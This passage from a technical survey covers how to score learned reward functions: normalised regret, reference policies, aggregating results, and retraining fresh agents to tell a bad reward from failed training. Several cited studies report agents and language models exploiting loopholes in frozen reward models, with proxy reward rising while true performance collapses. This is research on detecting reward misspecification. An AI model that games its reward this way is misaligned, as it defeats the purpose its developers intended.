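Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the EVD by the gap between the optimal policy and a uniformly random one. If that gap is 100, a regret of 10 becomes 10/100 = 0.10. A user can then ask for a loss of at most 10% without knowing the units of reward. In a 5-by-5 grid world, their upper bounds on this ratio came close to 0 within five or six demonstrations and were almost always correct.

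Subtracting the normalised EVD from 1 gives the normalised return,

(J_r(π) − J_r(π_rand)) / (J_r(π*_r) − J_r(π_rand)),

which is (30 + 60)/(40 + 60) = 0.90 in the example. A random policy scores 0, an optimal policy scores 1, and anything worse than random has a negative score with no lower limit. The score stays the same if the true reward is rescaled or shaped by a potential.

Skalse and colleagues divide instead by the range of returns in the environment, max J_r − min J_r. The result is always between 0 and 1, and here it is 10/140, or about 0.07. They argue that dividing by the size of the rewards would be misleading, because potential shaping can inflate them.

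For language models, Wen and colleagues replace the random policy with π₀, the model before training. If π₀ had earned 10 in the example, the score would be (30 − 10)/(40 − 10), or about 0.67.

| Score | Formula | In the example | With no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | J(π) | 30 | 40 |
| Regret, or EVD | J(π*) − J(π) | 10 | 0 |
| Normalised EVD | (J(π*) − J(π)) / (J(π*) − J(π_rand)) | 0.10 | 0 |
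| Normalised return | (J(π) − J(π_rand)) / (J(π*) − J(π_rand)) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Range-normalised regret | (J(π*) − J(π)) / (J(π*) − J(π_worst)) | 0.07 | 0 |
| Normalised drop ratio | (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)) | 0.67 if π₀ earns 10 | 1 |

All these scores rank policies in the same order within a single task, but their rankings can differ when an evaluator compares or averages scores across several tasks.

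### A formula to avoid copying

Knox and colleagues describe the normalised return in words much as above. They measure it from a uniformly random policy, state that optimal policies score 1, and call anything above 0.9 near-optimal. But the formula that they print in 2022 is

(V^π − V_rand) / V*.

This gives an optimal policy a score of 1 only if the random policy earns 0, or if V* means the gap between the optimal and random policies. In the example, the optimal policy would score 100/40 = 2.5 and the learned one 2.25. Every policy with a return above −24 would count as near-optimal, although −24 is only 36% of the way from random to optimal.

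The error can also make scores too low. If the optimal policy earns 40 and the random policy earns 10, the optimal policy scores 0.75 and no policy can pass the threshold. If the optimal policy's return is negative and the random policy's is even lower, the optimal policy gets a negative score. Some of the paper's own tasks would have this problem, since every step has a reward of -1 and reaching the destination sometimes adds no reward.

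The formula is probably a misprint, because the text around it requires the denominator to be the full gap, V* − V_rand. The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues repeats the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, uses the corrected denominator and keeps the threshold of 0.9. Anyone who reimplements the metric can catch the mistake by first scoring the two reference policies, which should get exactly 0 and 1.

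### The top of the scale

In a small task with known transitions, value iteration finds the exact optimum. It starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state that any action offers, until the values stop changing. Knox and colleagues did this on grids of at most a few hundred cells. They also used value iteration to find the policy for the learned reward, so a low score could not result from poor training.

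Larger tasks need a substitute for the optimal policy. Christiano and colleagues used agents trained directly on the hidden reward. Comparing against these agents shows how much return an engineer loses by learning the reward. But such an agent may not be optimal, in which case every score measured against it is too favourable. If training on the true reward reached a return of only 20 in the example, the learned policy would have a regret of −10 and a normalised return of 90/80, or about 1.13.

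When the data are demonstrations, a human expert is a natural reference, and using one requires no extra training run. The score then shows whether the agent does as well as the person, who may be far from optimal. Brown and Niekum prefer to compare with the optimal policy for each candidate reward, partly because that comparison still works when the demonstrations are noisy or incomplete.

An imperfect reference is also a problem for formulas that take an absolute value, such as EVD = |V^{π*} − V^π| in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When π* is truly optimal, the absolute value changes nothing, because V^π never exceeds V^{π*}. But if an imperfect expert replaces π*, a policy that beats the expert by 5 gets the same score as one that falls short by 5. The norm in inverse learning error has the same effect.

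### The bottom of the scale

A uniformly random policy is the usual floor in simulated control because it needs no training and anyone can reproduce it. But its return depends on details of the simulator. Suppose a designer adds a button that ends the episode with a large penalty. The random policy presses it often, so its return falls from −60 to −960, while the optimum stays at 40. A policy with a return of −60 now scores 0.90, the threshold for near-optimal, even though it does no better than the random policy did before the button was added.

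An advantage of using the worst policy as the lower reference is that no policy can score below it. But to find it, the evaluator has to maximise −r, which requires another round of training or planning. The worst policy may also perform so badly that every ordinary agent looks excellent by comparison.

Changing the floor can reverse a comparison between tasks. Suppose a second task also has an optimum of 40 and a learned policy that earns 30, but the random policy earns 0 and the worst earns −960. The regret is 10 in both tasks. The learned policy scores 0.90 in the first task and 0.75 in the second when the random policy is the floor, but 0.93 and 0.99 when the worst policy is the floor.

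The choice of floor can also change which of two reward-learning methods ranks higher. Say method X yields a return of 30 in both tasks, while method Y yields 20 in the first and 35 in the second. Y has the higher average score with random floors (0.84 against 0.83), but X has the higher average with worst-policy floors (0.96 against 0.93). A point of true return adds more to the score in a task where the gap between floor and top is smaller, so changing the floors changes the weight of each task.

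When the gap between the optimal and random returns is very small, a small loss causes a large drop in the normalised return. If the optimum is 40, random is 39.5 and the learned policy earns 39, its normalised return is −1, although it earns only one point less than the optimum. If every policy earns the same, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. Skalse and colleagues avoid this in their theorems by multiplying the other side of the inequality by the range instead of dividing by it. In an experiment, the simplest solution is to leave such tasks out and report how many there were.

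The floor can also be a policy that someone already uses. Besides normalised EVD, Trinh and colleagues propose measuring the percentage improvement over a baseline, such as a controller known to be safe but inefficient. This measure is useful to someone deciding whether to replace the old system. But a percentage of the baseline's return depends on where zero lies on the return scale. An improvement from 10 to 20 is 100%, but if every policy's return is 90 higher, the same improvement is from 100 to 110, or 10%.

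### References for language models

Random text is a poor floor for a language model. Suppose random text gets a gold reward of −20 and the starting model gets 1. Training on the gold reward raises the model to 3, and training on the learned reward raises it to 1.5. The score is then 21.5/23, or 0.93, measured from random text, but 0.5/2, or 0.25, measured from the starting model. The second figure is more informative, because the starting model would already score 21/23, or 0.91, measured from random text.

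The top also needs more care. Without any restriction, the optimal policy gives whichever response has the highest gold score, which may be a strange text that exploits the gold model's own mistakes. Wen and colleagues therefore define regret within a KL budget. If the trained policy has moved a KL divergence of λ from its starting point, they compare it with the best and worst policies that stay within the same distance:

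regret = (max J(π′) − J(π)) / (max J(π′) − min J(π′)), over all π′ with KL(π′ ‖ π₀) < λ.

In theory, the best policy under such a budget comes from multiplying the starting probability of each response y to a prompt x by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. The rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. It is also hard to make training stop at a chosen KL divergence.

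They therefore estimate the loss with the normalised drop ratio,

(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where π* is the starting model trained on the gold reward, and π is the same model trained on the proxy with identical settings. The name is confusing, because a higher ratio means a smaller drop. A ratio of 1 means no loss, 0 means that training on the proxy achieved nothing, and a negative ratio means that it made the model worse.

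How well this approximates the KL-budget definition depends on the optimisation method. One method they use is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. If the gold model and the proxy choose from the same candidates, the gold model's choice is by definition the best available, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. Suppose four candidates have gold rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average, 3, estimates J(π₀), and the gold model picks the response worth 6. If the proxy picks the one worth 2, the ratio for this prompt is (2 − 3)/(6 − 3), or −0.33.

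Their other method is reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Two such runs can end at different distances from the starting model even with identical settings. Part of the difference between π and π* may then come from one model having moved further, and the gold-trained model may not be the best possible at its distance.

### When several policies are optimal

Ties between optimal policies make both the score and the definition of misspecification ambiguous. For example, a robot can wait in a room or leave. The true reward is −1 for every step, including the one on which it leaves, and γ is 0.999. If r̂ is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under r̂. The policy that leaves at once has a true return of −1, and the policy that waits forever has a true return of −1,000. Their average is −500.5. A policy that leaves with probability 1/2 at each step takes two steps on average to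 leave and earns about −2.

Knox and colleagues use a policy that chooses with equal probability among all the actions that are optimal under r̂ in the current state. This is easy to reproduce, but here it gives a completely uninformative reward a return close to the best possible.

Another option is to average the true return over all policies that are optimal under r̂. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this option in their 2026 work on tasks such as pandemic lockdowns, but decided against it. Their tasks are long and have continuous states, so finding even one optimal policy is intractable. The average also needs a rule about which policies to include, because when optimal policies tie, infinitely many random mixtures of them are also optimal.

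A cautious evaluator can ask for the worst case. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a bound for tasks that last H steps. From any state, a policy that is optimal under r̂ has a regret of at most

2H · max |Q*_r − Q*_r̂|,

where the maximum is over all states, actions and time steps. The proof works for an arbitrary optimal policy, so the way of breaking ties is irrelevant. If the two Q* functions never differ by more than 0.1 and the task lasts ten steps, the regret is at most 2. The bound can be very loose, however. If r̂ is exactly ten times r, the regret is 0, but the Q* values differ greatly.

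In a small task, the evaluator can compute the best and worst cases directly. The evaluator first finds all the actions that are optimal under r̂, then runs value iteration on the true reward, restricted to those actions, once to maximise it and once to minimise it. For the robot in the room this gives −1 and −1,000, and such a wide gap indicates that r̂ does not determine the important decision. Exact ties are rare when r̂ is a neural network, but near-ties are common, and small errors in r̂ or in training then decide which action the policy takes.

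### Combining tasks and runs

The true return is already an average over a policy's runs, so it can hide rare disasters even in a single task. In the example, a policy that earns 30 every time has a normalised return of 0.90, and so does one that earns 40 in 99 runs out of 100 and −960 in the other. If the true reward gives disasters the right weight, the two policies are equally good by definition. An evaluator who doubts that weight should also report the distribution of returns.

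Most studies then combine scores from several tasks and from several training runs with different random seeds. Knox and colleagues report the share of 100 random grid worlds in which a method scores above 0.9. This share is easy to understand, and no single task can dominate it. But scores of 0.89 and −1,000 both count as failures, as does a score of exactly 0.90, like that of the policy in the example.

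The mean has the opposite problem, because one very low score can dominate it. With γ at 0.999 and a reward of −1 per step, a policy that never finishes the task has a return of −1,000. According to the 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues, such policies can have normalised returns of −1,000 or even −10,000. If 99 tasks score 1 and the last scores −1,000, the mean is −9.0, and if the last scores −10,000, the mean is −99. Knox and colleagues regard both as much the same kind of failure, so they raise every score below −1 to −1 before averaging, which makes the mean 0.98 in either case. This makes sense if all the failures are policies going round in circles, but it hides the difference if some failures are really ten times as harmful as others.

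The median is the middle score, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. A few extreme values have little effect on either. Suppose three methods each produce 20 scores. Method A always scores 0.85. Method B scores 1 nineteen times and −3 once. Method C scores 0.92 twelve times and 0 eight times.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
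| Median | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Share above 0.9 | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Lowest score | 0.85 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

Method A has the best mean but the worst success rate. Method C has a higher median than A, though it does no better than random two times in five. Method B's median and interquartile mean are perfect, but neither would change if its one failure were a thousand times worse. B is probably the best choice for a video game. For insulin dosing, the lowest score matters most, but many summaries omit it.

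Training is unreliable if one seed in ten fails on every task, but if all seeds fail on one task in ten, the learned reward may be wrong in that environment. The overall mean can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a table of scores by task and seed.

To compare two methods, the evaluator can also pair their scores task by task. Knox and colleagues apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour the same method. A difference of 1,000, if it is the largest, counts only as the highest rank, so the test gives little weight to a rare catastrophe. It shows whether one method tends to do better, but not by how much.

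No way of combining the scores can reveal a failure that never occurred in the sample. If 30 runs contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still nearly 10%. With 100 such runs the bound is about 3%, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

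## Training the agent to be scored, and separating a bad reward from failed training

The scores so far apply to a given trained policy, but with a method like that of Christiano and colleagues, an evaluator must choose between two agents. The co-trained agent learns while the reward is still changing. A fresh agent starts from random initialisation and trains only on the final reward. Either could be called "the agent trained on the learned reward", but their true returns can differ greatly.

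### What a co-trained agent's score measures

In each round of preference learning, the agent acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the fitting procedure updates r̂. The agent then continues from where it was, so after T rounds it has trained on a series of rewards, r̂₁, …, r̂_T. Its true return depends on the whole series, but anyone who reuses the reward later gets only r̂_T.

Suppose a robot must cross a room and pick up a cup. In the early rounds it learns to approach the cup, and in the later rounds it learns to lift it without spilling. By then nearly every new clip shows a robot already at the cup. If r̂_T assigns a high reward to a far corner of the room, the co-trained robot will probably never go there, because it goes straight to the cup. A robot trained from scratch moves at random at first and may well reach the corner before the cup.

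The rounds of feedback also repair the errors in r̂ that the co-trained agent exploits, but leave the others in place. When the agent starts exploiting an error, the next batch of clips shows the bad behaviour, people mark it as worse, and the error disappears.

Gleave and colleagues measured the difference in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two of their rewards came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. In AIRL, a neural network learns to tell an expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent trains to make its moves look like the expert's. The reward comes from that network, so the method always produces a co-trained agent. The other learned rewards came from preferences and from regression on the true reward's values. The team then trained fresh agents on every reward with nine random seeds, in the original maze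 and in one with the wall moved. The table shows the average true returns, and values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Co-trained agent | Fresh agent | Fresh agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

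The agent co-trained with the last reward in the table did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, but fresh agents did worse with that reward than with any of the other three learned rewards. The team chose each AIRL reward as the best of five attempts by true return, which should have favoured the method. They attribute the poor results with fresh agents to the AIRL rewards being reasonable for the moves the co-trained agent makes but not for the different moves of an agent starting from scratch.

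A co-trained agent can also make a reward look worse than it is. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) fitted rewards to 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They counted how often an agent, moving between hexagonal cells about 7 km wide, reached its destination within 512 moves. The agent co-trained with PEMIRL, a method that extends AIRL with a summary of each ship's habits, reached only 4.2% of destinations, compared with 8.9% for random moves. New agents trained on the same frozen reward reached 59.2%.

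Reaching the destination is a crude measure of what a ship's captain wants, and the fresh agents took less direct routes than the real ships. But the comparison still shows that a poor co-trained agent doesn't rule out a usable reward. Adversarial training is often unstable, and the agent may have failed to adapt to a reward that kept changing.

Whether a fresh agent's score matters depends on how the reward will be used. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, accept that someone who only needs a passable policy for the training environment can keep the co-trained agent and discard the reward. They argue that such a method learns a policy and only uses a reward to get there. The reward is worth having in its own right if someone later wants to train a different kind of agent on it, use a stronger algorithm, or move to a new environment.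 For those purposes, the fresh agent's score is the relevant one.

### Training a fresh agent

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze r̂, including any rescaling of its output.
2. Reinitialise everything that the agent has learned.
3. Train on r̂ alone, with several random seeds.
4. Score the resulting policies by the true reward, next to reference agents that had the same algorithm and the same amount of training.
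5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in an altered environment.

Rescaling needs care, since a training algorithm can fail on a reward just because its values are too large or too small. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that the scale strongly affected whether training was stable, and they chose theirs by trial and error. An evaluator who tunes the scale for the true reward but not for the learned one will overstate the regret.

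Reinitialising has to cover more than the policy network. Many algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent continues to learn from. If the co-trained agent's experience stays in the buffer, the new agent can learn from it where to go, and the test no longer measures whether r̂ can guide an untrained agent.

Learning the reward and training on it both involve chance, so a test needs to repeat both. McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards per setting and trained five fresh agents on each. Those 50 results are not independent, because five agents share each reward. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 10 between rewards, and another 10 between agents trained on the same reward. The standard error of the mean is then √(100/10 + 100/50), or about 3.5. Using fifty rewards with one agent each would reduce it to 2.0, while ten rewards could not bring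 it below 3.2 with any number of agents. However, with one agent per reward it is impossible to tell whether a bad result came from an unlucky reward or an unlucky training run.

The differences between rewards can be large. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues ran the original PEMIRL code, fresh agents reached an average of 35% of destinations, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three seeds. One of the three rewards produced an agent that was barely better than random. Testing a single seed could therefore have given a result far from the average.

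Nobody would start a language model from random initialisation, because it would have to learn to write first. The nearest equivalent is to return to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways of starting each round when developers alternate between collecting preferences and training. Restarting from the original model each round, and fitting the reward model to the preferences from all rounds together, led to consistently less overoptimisation and better policies. A policy carried over from the previous round kept the damage from earlier reward models, and after the second round it could not recover. Its score in a later round is therefore little evidence of how good the latest reward model is. However, restarting also discards any real progress the policy made in earlier rounds.

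### What happens when researchers retrain

As a brief check in a 2018 study of nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the learned reward from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The original agents had learned alongside the reward models, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them generated from the game's score.

The new agents did not do significantly better than the co-trained ones in any game, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than a changing one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The reward predicted by r̂ rose steeply during training while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in r̂. While the reward was still being updated, labellers could mark such behaviour as bad as soon as it became common, and the team found lasting exploitation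 only when the reward was frozen. They concluded that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. This is sensible advice for training a good Atari player, but it also means that the final reward was not enough to train one without further human feedback.

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes retraining fail. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They learned each reward function from 2,000 synthetic comparisons collected over 50 rounds. They varied only the co-trained agent's total training time, from 1 million to 8 million steps.

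More training raised the co-trained agent's true return but lowered the return of fresh agents trained on the resulting reward. A researcher who looked only at the co-trained agents would have chosen the largest training budget, which produced the worst reward for training new agents.

The likely reason is coverage, the range of behaviour in the comparisons. With 8 million steps, the agent trains for 160,000 steps between rounds instead of 20,000. It becomes good early, and most of the remaining comparisons are between two clips of competent running. In an example dataset from the largest budget, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, whereas one from the smallest budget covered the range of true rewards much more evenly. A reward fitted to the first dataset is trained on few examples of the change from bad running to good, which is what a new agent needs to learn.

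McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Their evidence is indirect because they changed the amount of training and saw coverage change with it, but did not vary coverage on its own. The pattern also did not appear in a 10-by-10 gridworld with a reward in one corner, where training the co-trained agent for longer did not visibly hurt the performance of fresh agents. They suggest that such a small task allows few intermediate cases. Either the agent finds the optimal policy for r̂ in every round, and a fresh agent does too, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely.

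A second gridworld, "stay inside", shows more clearly how poor coverage does harm. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inner and an outer half, and the agent earns true reward for staying in the inner half. Co-trained agents spent most of their time there, so the comparisons left the reward for much of the outer half undetermined. With a single neural network as r̂, some fresh policies did much better than the co-trained agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network had assigned some outer cells a higher reward than any inner cell.

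Failed training cannot explain these failures, because the researchers computed the policy directly from r̂, apart from a small amount of deliberate randomness. The grid is small enough to make this possible.

They then replaced the single network with the average of five, each fitted to a different random resample of the comparisons. The co-trained agents did about as well as before, but every fresh policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The networks agree where there are data and make different mistakes elsewhere. If one of them wrongly gives a cell a reward of 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, too low to draw the agent away from inner cells worth 10. Averaging would not correct an error that all five networks share, such as one from the labels.

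The effect of freezing a reward also appears in language models. In *Cooper* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems with a frozen reward model peaked at 58% accuracy on a standard test set, then fell below 52% around step 120, as its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the researchers kept updating the reward model alongside the policy, accuracy rose to 58.05% and the reward stayed around 0.5. That accuracy resulted from the whole series of reward models, so it would not justify giving the last one to another team to train on.

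### Repeating the test in an altered environment

Even training a fresh agent can't expose errors like the one in the first section's example, where the reward worked perfectly until state A became unreachable. To find such errors, the evaluator has to change the environment so that the best behaviour changes but the true reward stays the same.

The agent needs to be retrained after the environment changes. In PointMaze, a policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the wall in the changed one, however good its reward was. Gleave and colleagues therefore trained new agents in the changed maze on each frozen reward, and others on the true reward. The preference and regression rewards passed this test, but the two AIRL rewards failed again.

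Vaidheeswaran and colleagues got better results with the standard form of AIRL, which is designed for this kind of transfer. It splits the learned function into a reward that depends only on the state and a potential-shaping term. New agents trained on only the state-based reward reached 81% of destinations in the Arctic test, the best result of any method they tried. But the first AIRL reward in the PointMaze table was also state-only, so this design doesn't guarantee good results.

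*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the total error in a new environment into an error in the reward, which comes from the original demonstrations, and an error in estimating long-term values, which comes from limited data about the new environment. One way to isolate the reward error is to choose a task where the value error is zero. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a simulated recommender system whose users tire of seeing the same thing. Its dynamics are simple enough to calculate the optimal policy for each learned reward exactly. The researchers left two other tasks, including a driving simulator, out of this test, partly because approximate planning would have made the result harder to interpret.

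They then made each user's favourite genre less and less available, which pushed the policies into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered. For every additional 10% of time spent in such situations, the normalised return of two existing methods fell by about 17 points. The paper's own method, which shares information between tasks, showed no clear change. A policy that directly copied the demonstrated behaviour was competitive in the original environment but got worse as the environment changed. Testing only in the original environment would have missed most of these differences.

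Some failures in a new environment are due more to missing data than to a poor method. As long as A is reachable, demonstrations will never show whether the user prefers B or C, but a single demonstration with A blocked would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Because demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, its method first goes through all the available environments in turn, then picks those that most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The evaluator's altered environment should not be one of them, or it will no longer be new when the reward is tested there.

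### Negative regret

In the changed maze, agents trained on the preference reward earned −5.04 and agents trained on the true reward earned −6.59. The measured regret of the preference reward is therefore

−6.59 − (−5.04) = −1.55.

Chance is unlikely to explain the negative regret here, because the 95% intervals don't overlap (−7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward and −5.22 to −4.88 for the preference reward). Regret against a truly optimal policy can't be negative, so training on the true reward did not find the best policy.

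The first interval is almost four times as wide as the second, which suggests that some of the nine agents trained on the true reward did badly. The preference reward may have been easier to learn from, as the rewards from human labels seem to have been in Ant and Enduro.

The weak reference makes the regret of the other rewards look too low as well. The state-only AIRL reward has a measured regret of 16.1 in the changed maze, but its real regret is at least about 17.7, because a policy with a return of −5.04 exists. The real regret of the preference reward is unknown. Using its own policy as the new reference would give it a regret of exactly 0, but only because no better policy has been found so far.

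To get a better reference, the evaluator can train longer on the true reward, use more seeds, or take the best policy that any method has found and continue training it on the true reward. Picking the highest-scoring of many policies favors those with lucky measurements, so the winner should be scored again on new runs. Reporting negative regrets, instead of rounding them up to zero, lets readers judge how far to trust the reference.

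### Comparing two policies under both rewards

A fresh agent may get a low true return because its reward is bad, or because it failed to maximise a good one. The same-budget reference agents in step 4 partly separate these cases. If they also do badly, the algorithm is probably too weak for the task. If they do well, the algorithm can solve the task given the right reward, but r̂ may still be harder to learn from than r, for example because its values are badly scaled or give an untrained agent too little guidance.

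A better check is to score both policies under both rewards. Let π be the policy trained on r̂ and π_ref the reference policy, and suppose π earns less true return than π_ref. The evaluator already has J_r(π) and J_r(π_ref), and can measure J_r̂(π) and J_r̂(π_ref) by running both policies, without further training.

If J_r̂(π) is greater than J_r̂(π_ref), the reward is at fault. Training found a policy that collects more learned reward than the reference does, which is what it was supposed to do, but that policy is worse. If π_ref is the only optimal policy for the true reward, r̂ is also misspecified by the definition from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The proof takes one line:

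J_r̂(π*_r̂) ≥ J_r̂(π) > J_r̂(π_ref).

So π_ref is not optimal under r̂, and any policy optimal under r̂ must earn less true return than π_ref. This holds even if π is poorly trained.

If J_r̂(π) is less than J_r̂(π_ref), training failed. The reference policy earns more learned reward than π, and training on r̂ should have found a policy that earns at least as much as the reference. We can't tell from this result whether r̂ is a good reward function, because the agent didn't maximise it properly.

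*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, gives an example where a bad reward and failed training look the same from outside. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and should reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight moves away. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into either of two pits, and −0.1 for every other move. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode, and γ is 0.95. Students can change the reward for the pits. If they set it to either +5 or +20, the agent tends to walk into a pit.

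The nearest pit is four moves from the start, so the discounted return of walking straight into it is −0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) plus 0.95³ times the value of the pit. The returns are as follows.

| Policy | True reward (pits −10) | Altered reward (pits +5) | Altered reward (pits +20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, enters a pit | −8.86 | 4.00 | 16.86 |
| Reference, reaches the goal | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 |

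The trained policy has a regret of 15.24 whether the pits are worth +20 or +5. At +20, it earns far more altered reward than the reference policy, so the reward is wrong. At +5, it earns less than the reference policy, so the agent has not learned properly. It came across a pit first and did not explore enough to find that the goal is worth more. The boundary between the two cases is a pit value of about 7.8, where both policies earn the same altered reward.

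In a grid this small, Jueng can compute the optimal policy for the altered reward and confirm that it leads to the goal when the pits are worth +5. In a larger task this is usually impossible, and the second case is then inconclusive. Suppose one pit is worth +5 and the other +20, and the agent has found only the first. Its policy earns 4.00 against 6.38 for the reference, so training has failed. But the reward is also wrong, because a better-trained agent would find the second pit and earn 16.86 with no change in true return.

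The first case has its own exception when the reference is not optimal. Suppose that the trained policy, the reference and the best possible policy have true returns of 30, 35 and 40, and learned returns of 7, 5 and 9. The learned reward r̂ wrongly ranks the trained policy above the reference. But the best policy is also the best under r̂, so r̂ is not misspecified, and further training could produce ideal behaviour. The test has still found a real error in r̂, which harms any agent whose training stops too early.

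*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) introduced the hackable rewards described in the first section. Almost every pair of rewards is hackable, so finding some pair of policies that r̂ and r rank differently is unsurprising. The test is informative because one policy in the pair was actually trained on r̂, and the other is the kind of policy that people wanted.

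### The test on real robots and games

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report nearly everything needed to apply the test to a modern learned reward. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with the same algorithm and budget, but used the simulator's own record of whether the drawer was open as the reward. They did five training runs with each reward. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%.

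| Change after training on | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | +0.137 |
| The simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | +0.062 |

The Robometer-trained policies have a higher Robometer score but a lower success rate, which suggests a bad reward rather than failed training. The evidence from success rates alone is weak, because the 95% interval for the 3.7-point difference just reaches zero. The evidence is much stronger if the true reward also counts the harm of opening the wrong drawer. With +1 for the right drawer and −1 for the wrong one, training on the simulator's record raises the average return by 0.123, while training on Robometer lowers it by 0.007. The result carried over to a physical robot arm, where the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0%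 for the others.

In a second version of the experiment, with a different starting policy, the result was less clear. The Robometer-trained policies were 4.9 points less successful than the reference policies, but their Robometer scores differed by only 0.006, with a margin of error of 0.022. At most, this tie suggests that Robometer gives an agent little reason to choose the better policy. It does not show that training failed or that Robometer ranks the policies in the wrong order.

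The two policies can also come from the same training run. In the three Atari games where Ibarz and colleagues saw the score collapse, the agent had more learned reward and less true reward late in training than it had earlier. This is the first case of the test, with the earlier agent as the reference. For the PointMaze agents that scored −27.3, the natural reference is the co-trained agent, which scored −5.43. Gleave and colleagues do not list the returns of either under the learned reward, so we cannot complete the test from their table. However, they also compared the reward functions directly and found the AIRL rewards to be far from the true one.

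A fair comparison uses the same starting states, discounting and frozen r̂ for both policies. The units of r̂ don't matter, because the test only compares which policy has the higher learned return. If training included a penalty, the comparison should include it too. For example, suppose a language model is trained with a penalty of 0.05 per unit of KL divergence. If the trained policy has a learned reward of 5 and a divergence of 10, its total is 4.5. A reference policy with a reward of 6 and a divergence of 40 has a total of 4.0. An evaluator who left out the penalty would wrongly conclude that training had failed.

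When the test indicates failed training, one way to investigate is potential shaping, which can make a reward easier to learn from without changing its optimal policies. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tried this with the unreliable rewards from the original PEMIRL code. The share of destinations reached rose from 35% to 43% on average, and from 9% to 20% for the worst seed. Results vary too much between seeds to be sure of the gain, but it fits their suspicion that the rewards contained useful information on a scale that made it hard to learn.

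Another option is to start a new agent from the reference policy and train it on r̂. This agent starts with a higher learned return than the failed agent ever reached. If its learned return rises while its true return falls, the new policy and the reference form a pair of the first kind, and the reward is at fault. If both returns hold steady, training on r̂ at least doesn't make a good agent worse, although r̂ may still be a poor reward for training an agent from scratch.

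## Tracking true reward as optimisation increases

The scores discussed so far describe an agent at one point, usually the end of training. A final score of 0.5 may belong to an agent that improved steadily, or to one that reached 0.9 halfway through and then got worse. In the second case, the learned reward was good enough to train a much better agent, but training went on too long. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to score the agent at several levels of optimisation and plot its true reward against them.

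Even in a small example, gold reward can peak and then fall while proxy reward keeps rising. Suppose a language model writes four responses to a prompt, and their gold rewards, in order of increasing proxy reward, are 1, 3, 6 and 2. Best-of-n sampling keeps the one of n candidates with the highest proxy reward. The table covers every way of drawing n of the four responses.

| n | Gold rewards of the responses kept | Average |
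|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 6, 2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |

The proxy makes the responses better with n = 2, but an evaluator who tested only n = 4 would conclude that it makes them worse. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of averaging, which gives the whole curve from a single pool of responses.

### What to plot

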